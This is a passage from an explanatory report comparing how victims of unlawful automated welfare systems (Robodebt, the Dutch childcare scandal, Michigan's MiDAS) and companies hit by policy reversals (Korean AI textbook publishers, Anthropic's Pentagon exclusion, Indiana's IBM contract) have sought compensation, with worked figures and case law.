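| Legal costs of the second settlement | 13.5 | Costs |
| Administration of the second settlement | Up to 60 | Costs |
| Total | About 2,424 | |

More than 40 per cent of the total is money the government demanded but never received. The government has paid or promised about A$1.41 billion in cash, of which A$751 million is refunds of the claimants' own money. It has to pay the remaining A$660 million or so because it took the claimants' money unlawfully.

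The figure for uncollected debts is also uncertain. In 2020, nestegg reported that the government had agreed to drop only A$398 million. The larger figure may include debts that officials had already reduced. Using the smaller figure would bring the total to about A$1.8 billion without changing the cash cost.

### The Dutch minimum of €30,000

The Dutch government also offered a fixed sum, but a much larger one. Parents it recognises as victims of the childcare benefit scandal receive at least €30,000 (parliamentary papers on 1848.nl also mention this minimum). The government announced the payment in December 2020 and intended it to reach parents without their having to wait for a full review of their files. A recovery agency, UHT, makes a quick first check and later a full assessment. If the full assessment is higher than the sum already paid, the parent receives the difference.

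The standard calculation for parents whom officials had treated as suspects returns the benefit that the tax office reclaimed. It adds 25 per cent for material harm, €500 for distress for each half-year, and interest. Take a family that had to repay €10,000 and waited six years for a correction. Leaving out interest, they are due

10,000 + 2,500 + (12 × 500) = €18,500.

The family receives €30,000, of which €10,000 is restitution. If the office had reclaimed €40,000 from them, the calculation would give €56,000. A total for all the €30,000 payments therefore mixes restitution and compensation in proportions that differ from family to family.

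About 69,500 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's publications site. UHT had assessed nearly all of them by the end of 2025. Many families received the €30,000 years before UHT could have completed a full assessment, but they still needed one.

### The backlog in claims for actual loss

Parents whose losses exceed the standard calculation, for instance because they lost a house or business, can claim additional compensation. Most of the remaining work is on these claims. Parents can enter their losses on a government website, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which works out an amount. Both routes use the same principles. The website can produce an offer within a month, while SGH takes about three times as long and has waiting lists in some regions.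 Even so, four out of five parents choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Many probably don't want to submit a form to the ministry whose tax office caused their losses.

SGH completes about 300 cases a month but needs to complete at least 675 for everyone to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the current rate, those cases would take until about mid-2029. The state secretary now in charge, Sandra Palmen, was the legal adviser whose managers ignored her 2017 advice to compensate parents. She has set up a task force to speed up the work and warned that it may ask more of parents and their lawyers.

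### From half a billion euros to nearly twelve

In early 2020 the Dutch government set aside about €500 million for the parents, and by 2022 it expected to spend more than €5 billion. It had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, according to answers published by the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026). The government expected the total to be no more than €11.6 billion, according to a copy of the same answers on berthub.eu. In October 2026 NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reported that the budget was heading towards €12 billion and that thousands of formal objections were still undecided.

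Spending up to 2025 averages about €99,000 per applicant, including people UHT turned down. This covers much more than the €30,000 payments, because the state also took over many families' debts and gave children €2,000 to €10,000 each, depending on age. A high minimum payment gives people a strong reason to apply, and UHT had to assess every application.

Compensating victims' children could raise the cost further. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by a victim's children. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about it to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. If other courts follow the ruling, children whose losses exceed their fixed payment may be able to claim the rest.

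### DUO's refund without individual proof

In November 2024, the Dutch government announced that it would refund the grants and fines paid by more than 10,000 current and former students. The student finance agency had accused them of living with their parents after checks based on a risk profile. The government set aside €61 million, roughly €6,000 per student. Because the state had selected these students unlawfully, it abandoned the decisions that followed from the home visits.

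Some of the students had lived with their parents and will keep money they were not entitled to. To exclude them, officials would have had to work out where thousands of people had lived up to 12 years earlier, using evidence from the same inspections. The refund is restitution and includes no compensation for the discrimination or for having an inspector question the neighbours.

### Michigan and the right to damages

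By August 2017, Michigan had refunded about US$21 million to people it had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud. People who also wanted damages had to overcome the state's usual immunity from such claims. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the claimants argued that the agency had violated the due process clause of Michigan's constitution by seizing their tax refunds and wages without a fair procedure.

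In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people could seek damages for such a violation. It allowed exceptions where the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or where the legislature has provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied, since an appeal to the agency could return the money but could not compensate people for the harm caused by losing it. The dissenting judges thought the legislature should decide whether to create a right to damages. The ruling allowed the case to go ahead but did not decide how much the state owed. Three months later the state agreed to pay US$20 million.

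A judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,000 people were to share the money, less than US$7,000 each before legal fees. The state had reversed about 44,100 fraud findings, and the same sum divided among all of them would have been about US$450 per finding. The group was small partly because people had to give notice of a claim within six months. The court had ruled in 2019 that the six months began when the agency took the person's money, which saved some claims but not those of people who had lost their money more than six months before giving notice.

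### Speed against accuracy

The longest waits are for payments that depend on individual proof.

| Payment | System stopped | Paid or expected | What the person has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt refunds | November 2019 | Mostly late 2020 | Nothing |
| Robodebt interest | November 2019 | September 2022 | Nothing |
| Robodebt fixed compensation | November 2019 | October 2026 to March 2027 | A loss, if the government had not collected too much |
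| Robodebt assessed compensation | November 2019 | From mid-2028 | Each loss and its cause |
| Dutch childcare minimum | 2020 | From 2021 | That they were a victim |
| Dutch additional damage | 2020 | Offers due by the end of 2027 | What they lost |
| DUO refunds | June 2023 | Announced November 2024 | Nothing |
| Michigan settlement | August 2015 | Approved January 2024 | That the agency took their money within the time limit |

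The method of assessment does not explain the whole delay in Robodebt compensation, because the claim began only after the Royal Commission.

A flat sum can be cheaper than an assessment even when it overpays people. In an invented scheme, 900 people have each lost A$1,000 and 100 have each lost A$30,000, and assessing a claim costs A$2,000. Assessing everyone costs A$3.9 million in compensation and A$2 million in administration, or A$5.9 million. If the scheme instead offers a choice between A$1,750 and an assessment, the 900 take the flat sum and the other 100 ask to be assessed. The total falls to

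(900 × 1,750) + (100 × 30,000) + (100 × 2,000) = A$4.775 million.

The scheme overpays 900 people by A$750 each but avoids spending A$2,000 to assess each of them. The flat sum saves money as long as the overpayment is smaller than the cost of the assessment it avoids. Paying everyone the average loss of A$3,900 would cost even less, but the 100 worst affected people would each receive A$26,100 less than they lost.

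The choice works less well for people who cannot prove what they lost. Someone who lost A$30,000 but has no records may take A$1,750 because it is certain. The Dutch flat minimum is high enough to avoid much of this problem, which is one reason it costs so much more.

### Harm without a price

These schemes cover some of the worst harm only partly or not at all. When a Robodebt contributed to a death, the estate can claim funeral costs and the losses the person suffered while alive. A parent or partner can claim only if they developed a recognised psychiatric illness, so grief alone does not qualify. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick, whose sons died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices, spoke at the approval hearing.

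Felicity Button, one of those affected, told reporters that people had also divorced and gone bankrupt, according to The Independent. A claimant with enough evidence may be able to recover the financial cost of a bankruptcy, but the scheme has no separate payment for the breakdown of a marriage. In the Netherlands, some parents lost custody of their children while they were in debt, and although a payment can clear the debt, it cannot restore the years they lost with their children.

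## Companies' claims against governments that changed course

To recover their costs, the Korean publishers of AI textbooks have to show that the government promised them something and must pay for breaking the promise. Robodebt's victims were entitled to a refund because the Australian government had taken their money, but the publishers spent theirs on their own products, so the Korean state has nothing to give back. Governments often change policy, and most companies that lose money as a result are not compensated.

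### Four cases in the Korean courts

South Korean publishers were considering legal action before any class had used their AI textbooks. By December 2024, when the National Assembly first voted to reclassify the textbooks as educational material, they had invested tens to hundreds of billions of won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Facing Downgrade to 'Educational Materials'... Publishers Considering Legal Action*. The article also quotes the argument behind their later claims, that "none of the publishers would have started this project" if the product had been educational material from the start.

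In January 2025 the ministry let schools choose whether to use the textbooks. Choi reported that several firms sued it in April, citing losses from low adoption. In July, 14 publishers threatened further administrative suits and a constitutional complaint if the Assembly removed the materials' textbook status, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Assembly did so in August, and in November publishers filed the constitutional complaint with teachers, parents and pupils. They argue that the law violates proportionality and the protection of trust, the Korean version of legitimate expectation, under which an assurance can bind an authority if others reasonably relied on it.

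More than ten publishers then sued for damages in June 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Publishers File Multi-Billion Won Damages Lawsuit Against Government* dates the filing to 23 June, while Hong (2026), in *AI textbook publishers sue government for damages, three years after policy launch*, dates it to 22 June. The companies had agreed to keep the suit quiet because they still sell to schools and education offices under the ministry they are suing. Chunjae Education and Mirae N, which probably lost the most, are preparing their own suits.

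| Case | Claimants | What a win would bring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| School choice | Chunjae Textbook and YBM | Annulment of the decision to let schools choose | Dismissed 23 July 2026 |
| Subscription fees | Chunjae Textbook | Annulment of the ministry's fee notice | Dismissed 14 August 2026 |
| Constitutional complaint | Publishers, teachers, parents and pupils | An end to the 2025 reclassification | Likely to take two years or more |
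| Joint damages claim | More than ten publishers | About 200 billion won | Undecided |

### Two dismissals without a verdict

The Seoul Administrative Court dismissed the first two cases. Division 7 dismissed the suit over school choice (김, 2026, *'AI 교과서 축소' 반발 발행사들, 교육부 상대 행정소송 1심 각하*), and the publishers said they were considering an appeal (이데일리). Division 11 dismissed the suit over fees three weeks later (박).

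Both rulings were *gakha*, the Korean legal term for dismissing a suit that does not meet the conditions for a hearing. Cho's *Private Kindergarten 'Edufine Forced Nullification' Lawsuit Dismissed by Court* explains that such a dismissal ends the case without judging the claim itself. The article reports on an earlier case in which the same court issued a *gakha* dismissal against about 160 kindergarten principals who objected to compulsory state accounting software.

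Korean administrative courts hear a challenge only to an official decision that directly affects the claimant's legal position, and normally only if annulling it would still benefit the claimant. By July 2026 the second condition was clearly a problem for the publishers. Annulling the ministry's decision on school choice could not have made the products compulsory, because the August 2025 law had since removed their status as textbooks. A notice about textbook fees had also lost most of its practical importance.

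The dismissals therefore do not mean that the ministry acted lawfully. A Korean civil court hearing a damages claim can decide for itself whether it did, even if no administrative court has annulled the decision. But a win in the first case would have given the publishers a finding of illegality to use in the damages suit. They now have to prove illegality there themselves.

### Whether the ministry made a promise

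Korea's General Act on Public Administration requires authorities to protect people's legitimate and reasonable trust, unless doing so could seriously harm the public interest or other people. To apply this rule, courts ask whether an authority stated an official position, whether the claimant believed it without fault and acted on it, and whether the authority then harmed the claimant by going back on it.

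The publishers have good evidence of an official position. The ministry's statements to them in October 2023 were far more specific than a minister's speech about the future of education. The fee formula in the ministry's June 2023 plan was based on the same assumption of universal adoption, and the ministry was still preparing for mandatory selection in November 2024.

The state can reply that a ministry has no power to promise what parliament will do. The companies knew that the textbooks' status depended on a decree and that the money would come from education offices that had not agreed to pay. They were also experienced suppliers, and the ministry had openly replaced reimbursement of development costs with subscriptions. A company that accepts that change takes on the risk of poor sales, and it could have asked for a written guarantee before hiring hundreds of people.

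A 2003 Korean Supreme Court decision suggests which costs the textbook publishers might recover. The Korea International Trade Association had chosen a sculptor's design for a monument, then abandoned the project before signing a contract. The court held that the sculptor could recover costs he incurred only because he had a firm expectation of the contract, but not costs that every bidder incurs at its own risk, such as preparing a proposal. The publishers' case is not a failed contract negotiation, so the rule applies only by analogy. If a court followed it, the publishers would struggle to recover what they spent before October 2023, and much of what they spent on certification, which they might have failed. Spending after the Assembly's vote in December 2024 would also be doubtful, because by then everyone knew the policy was in danger. The claim is strongest for the 14 months in between,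 when the publishers did most of the development.

### Which act was unlawful

Under Korea's State Compensation Act, the state pays when an official causes damage by breaking the law intentionally or negligently. The publishers therefore have to show such a violation, not just that they trusted the government and lost money.

The companies could point to three acts, including the August 2025 law and the ministry's January 2025 decision on school choice. The law did the most visible damage, but the Supreme Court treats lawmaking as a wrong only in exceptional cases, such as when a law plainly contradicts the constitution. The constitutional complaint is therefore important to the damages claim, although a ruling may come too late for companies already cutting staff. The limit on claims over lawmaking doesn't apply to the January decision, because the ministry made it. However, the Assembly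 was trying to remove the textbooks' status altogether at the time, so the ministry could argue that a compromise was reasonable.

The third act is the original promise. The publishers could argue that the ministry was negligent to announce a mandate without securing the law, the money or the technical standards. The state audit's criticism of the late specifications lends this some support, but the argument is awkward for companies that spent the summer of 2025 defending the programme outside parliament.

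### How much of the loss came from the law

Letting schools choose had reduced demand before the law changed. Adoption had stalled in the 30 per cent range, Herald Business reports, and the head of Chunjae Textbook expected the law to cut it to 3 per cent at most. If revenue followed the share of schools, then of every 100 won publishers expected under a full mandate, school choice removed about 67 and the law about 30. A court that held the state responsible only for the law would have to exclude more than two-thirds of the lost revenue.

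The publishers can answer that the two steps should be considered together. The textbooks' status was already in doubt when schools were choosing in early 2025, and many schools may have declined them because they did not expect them to last. The ministry had also made adoption optional for only one year, so a mandate could have returned in 2026 if parliament had not changed the textbooks' status.

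Some publishers would have lost money even under a full mandate. The ministry promised a market for AI textbooks, but it didn't promise any one company a share of it. The fee formula divided pupils equally among publishers, so a publisher that attracted half the average number would have recovered only about half its costs.

The size of the loss is also disputed. *If the AI Textbook with 2 Trillion Invested Fails, 36,000 Livelihoods Threatened* (Financial News, July 2025) reported that more than 2 trillion won had been invested, but a year later the industry put private investment at 800 billion won. The larger figure probably includes public money, since publishers were then using an estimate of 1.2 trillion won for government spending. The joint claim is for a quarter of the 800 billion, partly because the two companies with the largest losses have not joined it.

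### The public interest in changing course

Even where trust deserves protection, Korean courts weigh it against the public interest. The reversal spared the state years of subscription fees for software that most pupils at adopting schools had never opened. In a constitutional law article, 박 argues that the programme failed to provide the equal education the constitution promises, because the technology was not yet good enough to close gaps between pupils and the policy worsened the exclusion of disabled pupils. If a court accepted even part of this argument, it would see that parliament had good reason to act.

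However, compensation would not force any school to use the software. A court can let the new policy stand and still decide that taxpayers should share the cost of the old one, because they benefit from the change. The Constitutional Court gives more weight to trust when the state steered people towards a particular investment than when they took an opportunity the law offered. The publishers fit the description of people steered by the state fairly well, since the ministry set the subjects, the standards and the timetable.

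One economic argument against full compensation is that a company that knows the state will cover its losses has little reason to ask whether a policy is likely to survive the next election, so it will spend too much on doubtful ones. With no compensation, companies will charge more for the risk or stay away. 박 describes this reluctance in Korea, where uncertainty about policy is discouraging firms from long-term investment. Paying proven costs but no lost profit is a sensible middle position, because a company then cannot gain from a mandate that fails.

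### Promises without contracts in English and EU law

English courts protect a legitimate expectation only if the promise behind it was clear, unambiguous and without relevant qualification. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman and a few other patients a home for life, and the Court of Appeal held that closing it would be an abuse of power. The judges stressed that the promise was made to few people and that keeping it would have mainly financial consequences for the authority. A commercial supplier challenging a change of national policy has a much weaker case, because courts give ministers more discretion over such policy.

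Winning might not bring any money either. An English court can quash the decision or order the authority to reconsider, but breach of a legitimate expectation does not by itself give a right to damages. A company needs another legal basis, and British solar installers found one in human rights law. In 2011 the government proposed to cut a subsidy for solar panels earlier than it had announced, and the courts held that the proposal was unlawful. The installers then sought damages for lost business. In *Breyer Group v Department of Energy and Climate Change* (2015), the Court of Appeal held that their signed contracts counted as possessions, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects, but that business they only hoped to win did not. On that approach, a textbook publisher could claim for subscriptions that schools had already signed, but not for its forecast of sales up to 2028.

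EU law allows damages, though rarely. The claimant must have received precise and unconditional assurances from an authorised source, a prudent business must have been unable to foresee the change, and the breach must be sufficiently serious. Dutch dairy farmer J. Mulder had accepted a European payment to stop selling milk for five years. When he wanted to start again, new rules gave him no quota. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1988 that the rules violated his legitimate expectations, and in 1992 that he and others in his position should receive their lost income, minus what they had earned or could have earned from other work. The farmers got nothing for a later period, when a replacement rule gave them a quota of 60 per cent of their former production, because the court did not consider that breach serious enough.

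A textbook publisher would have to make similar deductions for the code and exercises it can reuse in other products and for the engineers it has moved to new projects.

### Winstar and contracts about a change in law

Companies do better when a contract states who bears the risk that the law will change. The leading American case, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), arose from the collapse of hundreds of savings banks in the 1980s. The regulator lacked the money to pay off all the depositors, so it persuaded healthier banks to take over failing ones. In return, it let them record the amount by which a failing bank's debts exceeded its assets as an asset called "supervisory goodwill". They could count this goodwill toward the legal minimum of capital and write it off over decades.

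In 1989 Congress passed a law that sharply restricted the practice. Banks that had met the capital rules immediately fell short of them, and regulators seized some of those banks. Three banks sued. The government argued that no contract can stop Congress from legislating, and that a public law does not breach a contract it happens to disrupt.

The Supreme Court ruled for the banks, seven to two. Justice Souter, writing for four of the justices, read the agreements as a promise to cover the banks' losses if the rules changed, which left the government free to change the law. He added that the banks would have been mad to take on such debts if a regulator could withdraw the accounting treatment at any time without paying.

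The Korean publishers make the same argument about their own investment, but they have no such contract. The ministry certified their products and announced a policy without agreeing to pay any of them if the Assembly removed the textbooks' status.

A contract of this kind still leaves the amount of damages open. One of the three banks, Glendale Federal, first won about US$909 million. An appeal court set that award aside, and the bank eventually received US$381 million for costs it had incurred in reliance on the deal. The final ruling came 15 years after the law changed. Courts often prefer to compensate proven costs rather than lost profits because nobody knows how a business would have done under rules that no longer exist.

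### Ending a contract without a breach

US federal contracts usually let the government end the contract whenever that is in its interest, which is called termination for convenience. A fixed-price contractor can then claim the cost of work already done, a reasonable profit on that work and the expense of closing down. It cannot claim the profit it expected on the rest of the contract. If it would have lost money on the full contract, the government reduces the payment to reflect that loss. A court will intervene if the government acted in bad faith, but bad faith is very difficult to prove.

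The rule makes it cheaper for a government to drop a system that doesn't work, and contractors can allow for the risk in their price. How much the rule protects contractors depends on what the contract covers. A firm hired to develop software gets its development costs back, but one that developed the software at its own expense and sells annual subscriptions may be due only the current year's fee.

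### One company under different rules

A hypothetical company spends US$40 million developing school software, US$10 million of it before the government gives any assurance. It expects US$66 million in fees and a further US$10 million in running costs, for a profit of US$16 million. The government cancels the mandate after the company has received US$6 million in fees but before it has incurred the running costs. The company can reuse work worth US$4 million, so it has lost US$30 million.

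| Rule | Calculation (US$ million) | Payment | Company's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforceable promise | None | 0 | −30 |
| English legitimate expectation, with no other basis for damages | None | 0 | −30 |
| Reliance loss after a specific assurance | 30 − 6 − 4 | 20 | −10 |
| Termination for convenience of a development contract, with 10 per cent profit on work done | 30 + 3 − 6 − 4 | 23 | −7 |
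| Contract in which the government bears the risk of a new law, with lost profit | 60 − 10 − 4 | 46 | +16 |

The second row assumes the court does not restore the mandate. The third and fourth rows leave out the US$10 million the company spent before it had an assurance or a contract. In the last row, the company receives the remaining US$60 million in fees, minus the running costs it avoids and the value of what it can reuse. A court that did not trust the sales forecast would award less, as happened to Glendale.

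The company can therefore lose US$30 million or gain US$16 million on the same software, built at the same cost, depending on which rule applies. Under all of the rules, the amount is the same whether or not the software helped pupils.

### The US defence department and Anthropic

The US defence department excluded the AI company Anthropic in 2026 over limits on how its product could be used, not over how well it worked. The department had signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025 worth up to US$200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and designated the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop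 using Anthropic's products, and gave the defence department and some others six months to phase them out.

The department relied on two laws. One lets it keep risky suppliers out of sensitive military computer systems, and the other lets federal agencies exclude suppliers that threaten their information technology. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, which reached conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found the designation under the first law to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked on 13 October for the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

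The government argues that a supplier able to influence how its model behaves could interfere with military operations, and the majority in Washington accepted this as a security risk. On this view, the armed forces should not have to ask a company which lawful missions its software will support. Anthropic argues that it stated its limits openly during a contract negotiation, and that the government used a power meant to counter sabotage and espionage to punish it for disagreeing. If the department disliked the terms, it could have ended the agreement and bought another model. The designation went further by also affecting what other military contractors could use.

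The US$200 million was a ceiling on spending, so it measures neither what the department owed nor what Anthropic lost. The company's executives told the California court that the dispute put at least hundreds of millions of dollars of its 2026 revenue at risk. A court can lift an unlawful exclusion, but the federal law companies usually use to challenge exclusions does not provide for damages. Anthropic could therefore win both cases and regain the right to sell to the government without compensation for the sales it lost in the meantime. The department must pay to replace Claude in its own systems whichever side wins.

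## Claims against the companies that built the systems

Companies that build automated decision systems seldom pay much when the systems fail. In several of the most expensive cases, there is no company to sue because a government body designed the system. Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt, and Ofqual wrote England's exam formula. Where a supplier wrote the software, it can often argue that officials gave it the rules it coded and accepted the result. Its contract usually also limits what it owes.

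A supplier is most exposed to claims when it departs from its instructions, as the contractor in Arkansas did when it miscoded cerebral palsy in the home care software. In Michigan, however, the unemployment agency itself decided that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud. A company that correctly codes an unlawful rule may have done what its contract required.

### Indiana's contract with IBM

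In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, US$1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate much of its welfare system. People would apply online or through a call centre instead of seeing a caseworker, and a central operation would handle applications from the whole state. The project automated paperwork under fixed eligibility rules and used no model learned from data.

According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), call-centre problems and late decisions appeared as soon as IBM introduced the system in a 12-county pilot area. The state still approved extending the system, which eventually reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties. Unemployment more than doubled in the recession, floods hit the state in 2008, and a new health insurance plan attracted far more applications than officials had predicted.

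Officials expressed satisfaction in public, and in October 2008 the head of the responsible division gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. The following March, the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, misfiled documents and letters that never reached claimants. In July, the two sides agreed on a plan to correct them. Soon after, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid warned Indiana that it was breaking federal rules.

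By September 2009 applications were still taking too long. The state decided to return decisions to local offices and bring back face-to-face meetings, an approach it called "Hybrid", but could not agree on a price with IBM. On 15 October it told IBM it was ending the contract for poor performance. IBM had received about US$437 million in fees. Each side sued the other on 13 May 2010, the state for more than US$170 million and IBM for more than US$52 million.

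### What made the breach "material"

Indiana could have ended its contract with IBM at any time without giving a reason. Ending it for cause put the state in a better position to claim damages and refuse some of IBM's fees, but the state then had to prove a breach that was "material considering this Agreement as a whole". Several smaller breaches could add up to a material one.

The trial judge ruled for IBM in 2012 and awarded it about US$62.7 million, including interest. He accepted that IBM had repeatedly missed its timeliness targets, but thought the state had received enough in return, including a paperless system, lower administrative costs and less fraud. By the time of the ruling, the state was seeking US$400 million, according to Law360 (2012), and its lawyers said they would appeal.

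The Court of Appeals reversed the main finding in 2014. It decided that the contract's central purpose, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court* reported, was to serve poor people in compliance with federal law, which IBM had failed to do.

In 2016 the state's highest court also found a material breach, but for a different reason. It held that when a contract sets its own test for a material breach, judges must apply that test instead of the general law. This contract listed eight measures of satisfactory performance, including whether the state was reasonably satisfied. IBM executives had testified that the state had good reason to be unhappy in 2009. IBM's failures together amounted to a material breach, although no single one was serious enough.

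The court rejected IBM's other arguments one by one:

- IBM had paid fixed sums for missing some targets. The contract said that these payments did not limit the state's right to terminate.
- The recession and floods had made the work harder. IBM could have requested changes because of the recession or given formal notice about the floods, and it had done neither.
- The new health plan had brought a surge of applications. The state had already paid IBM extra for that work.
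- The state had designed the plan to do without face-to-face meetings. IBM presumably would not have signed the contract if it had thought the plan unworkable.

IBM may have been right that the design was flawed, but it had accepted measurable targets for making that design work, which matters for any supplier of a mandated system. The officials' praise did not help IBM much either, because most of it compared the new system with the old one and dated from before 2009.

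### Why Indiana still owed IBM US$49.5 million

The case went back to a trial court so it could calculate the damages. Fortune (2017) reported that Judge Heather Welch awarded the state US$128 million and IBM nearly US$50 million in August 2017, and that IBM announced an appeal. The appeals did not change either sum. The total and the second row of this table are calculated from the final judgment.

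| Item | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Direct damages owed to the state | 125.0 |
| Other damages owed to the state | 2.7 |
| Total owed to the state | 127.7 |
| Less fees for subcontracts the state took over | −40.0 |
| Less equipment the state kept | −9.5 |
| Net payment to the state | 78.2 |

IBM had subcontracted much of the work, and the contract let the state take over those subcontracts for a fee. The state did so when IBM left. The Court of Appeals held that IBM should receive the fee despite its breach because the subcontracts were valuable to the state. It applied similar reasoning to the equipment charge. A government that dismisses a supplier but wants to keep the service running may therefore have to pay that supplier for the parts it keeps.

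IBM did not recover the fees it had agreed to defer, because they were not payable after a termination for cause. In total, the courts rejected more than US$53 million of IBM's claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg, the law firm that represented the state.

### A cap worth a tenth of the contract

The contract limited IBM's liability to US$125 million for direct damages and US$3 million for consequential damages. Direct damages cover the cost of getting the promised service elsewhere, while consequential damages cover later losses that result from the breach. The state received the full US$125 million for direct damages, which suggests its actual loss was larger. That amount was less than 10 per cent of the contract price and about 29 per cent of the fees IBM had already received.

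Suppliers argue that without caps they would have to charge every customer for the small chance of an enormous claim, or stop bidding for public work. That is a reasonable argument for some limit. But once losses reach the cap, the public pays for any further damage, even if the supplier caused all of it.

The outcome depended heavily on which limit applied. One judge, Geoffrey Slaughter, dissented when the Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award. He would have treated the extra cost of Hybrid as consequential damages, subject to the US$3 million limit, and he repeated this view in a later order (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). If that cost made up the whole US$125 million, his approach would have left the state owing IBM more than US$40 million.

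Case Clips (2019), a summary service run by the Indiana courts, explains that the award rested on the premise that Hybrid was "essentially the same" as the system IBM had agreed to deliver. On that view, the extra spending bought what IBM should have supplied. Slaughter's objection is serious for governments that reverse a policy. If an authority drops a failed system and builds something quite different, the supplier can argue that the authority changed its mind and should bear the cost of that change.

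The last part of the dispute was about interest. The Court of Appeals ordered the state to pay interest on IBM's US$49.5 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *COA upholds $78 million for state in IBM suit, awards IBM interest*, but the two sides kept arguing about when the interest should start. In June 2019 the state's highest court chose the date of the 2017 judgment. That October, almost ten years after the contract ended, it corrected the date to 14 March 2018, when the next session of the state legislature had ended.

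### Michigan claimants sue the contractors

Indiana could rely on its contract, but the people whom Michigan's MiDAS software wrongly accused of fraud had no contract with the companies that built it, so they had to find another legal basis. In March 2017, Patti Jo Cahoo and others filed a class action under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue over violations of their constitutional rights. The defendants included agency staff and two contractors, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions.

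FAST signed its contract in August 2011. It adapted its commercial software for the agency, built the templates for questionnaires and fraud notices, and trained staff. The agency supplied the if-then rules. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had also helped word the forms.

CSG, a consulting firm, started earlier and had a broader role. It helped write the request for bids, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". It also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. Once FAST was chosen, CSG ran the project office that kept the work on schedule and within budget.

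### When a company counts as the state

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so Section 1983 applies to a private company only if the company acted as part of the state. Courts look for a close link between the state and the particular conduct that caused the harm. Doing government work is not enough to show that link, and a firm that earns all its money from public contracts can still count as private.

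Judge David Lawson found such a link for both companies. Their employees worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses and answered to the same agency manager. CSG employees led teams that included state employees. CSG argued that the claimants had to prove a conspiracy, but Lawson held that a conspiracy was only one way to show joint action. He confirmed this in January 2022 in the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

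On this reasoning, a supplier that works closely with an agency takes on more legal risk than one that delivers a finished product and leaves. That could discourage the close cooperation a difficult project needs. But a company working inside an agency is also much more likely to notice that the software is harming people.

### "Following orders" as a defence

The companies first argued that the claimants lacked standing, the right to bring the case, which requires a real injury that can fairly be traced to the defendant. They called automatic decisions a "myth" and said that staff had decided most of these claimants' cases. Lawson replied in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government* that staff had applied the same rules as the software. The injury was losing property without adequate notice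 or a fair hearing, whether staff or software had made the decision.

The injury was fairly easy to trace to FAST, which had built the system. It was harder to trace to CSG, because advice alone does not make a consultant responsible for a client's free choice, but CSG had also managed the project.

To win damages, the claimants had to show not only a traceable link but also that the harm was foreseeable and would not have happened without the companies' conduct. The companies replied that the agency had made all the decisions, and CSG's contract gave it no power over policy. In March 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the claims go ahead. Judge Lawson compared CSG to a probation officer whose recommendation a judge adopts. The officer can expect the judge to follow the recommendation, even though the judge makes the decision.

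FAST had the better argument, because it had little control over the agency's policies and the agency had treated silence as fraud before FAST was involved. But FAST had agreed that its templates would comply with federal and state rules when delivered, and it maintained the system after launch. Lawson thought a jury should hear the conflicting evidence.

FAST also claimed to have followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson answered that this defence protects people who rely on the law as it stood at the time, and Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and establish the facts, a requirement the company could have found in the statute.

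### How the case shrank to four people

The claimants won most of the arguments about the companies' role, but in December 2020 Lawson refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. That ruling had the greatest effect on how much money was at stake. With 40,000 people in the case, even US$1,000 each would have come to US$40 million. In March 2021 he dismissed Hyon Pak, one of the five named claimants.

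In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in favour of the two remaining agency supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It held that the procedures used on the four remaining claimants had not violated any clearly established law. Officials are immune from damages unless the law was clear when they acted. Private contractors do not have this immunity, so the companies that had carried out the agency's policy stayed in the case after the officials who had approved it were no longer defendants. The claimants would still have had to convince a jury that the procedures were unconstitutional.

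They settled instead. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that the four received US$180,000 between them, an average of US$45,000 each before any legal fees. Their lawyers said they were pleased. Both companies said they would clearly have won at trial, and FAST said the claimants had conceded it was not responsible for any of the harm. The settlement came after the June 2023 ruling and before a judge approved the state's own settlement with claimants in January 2024 (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024).

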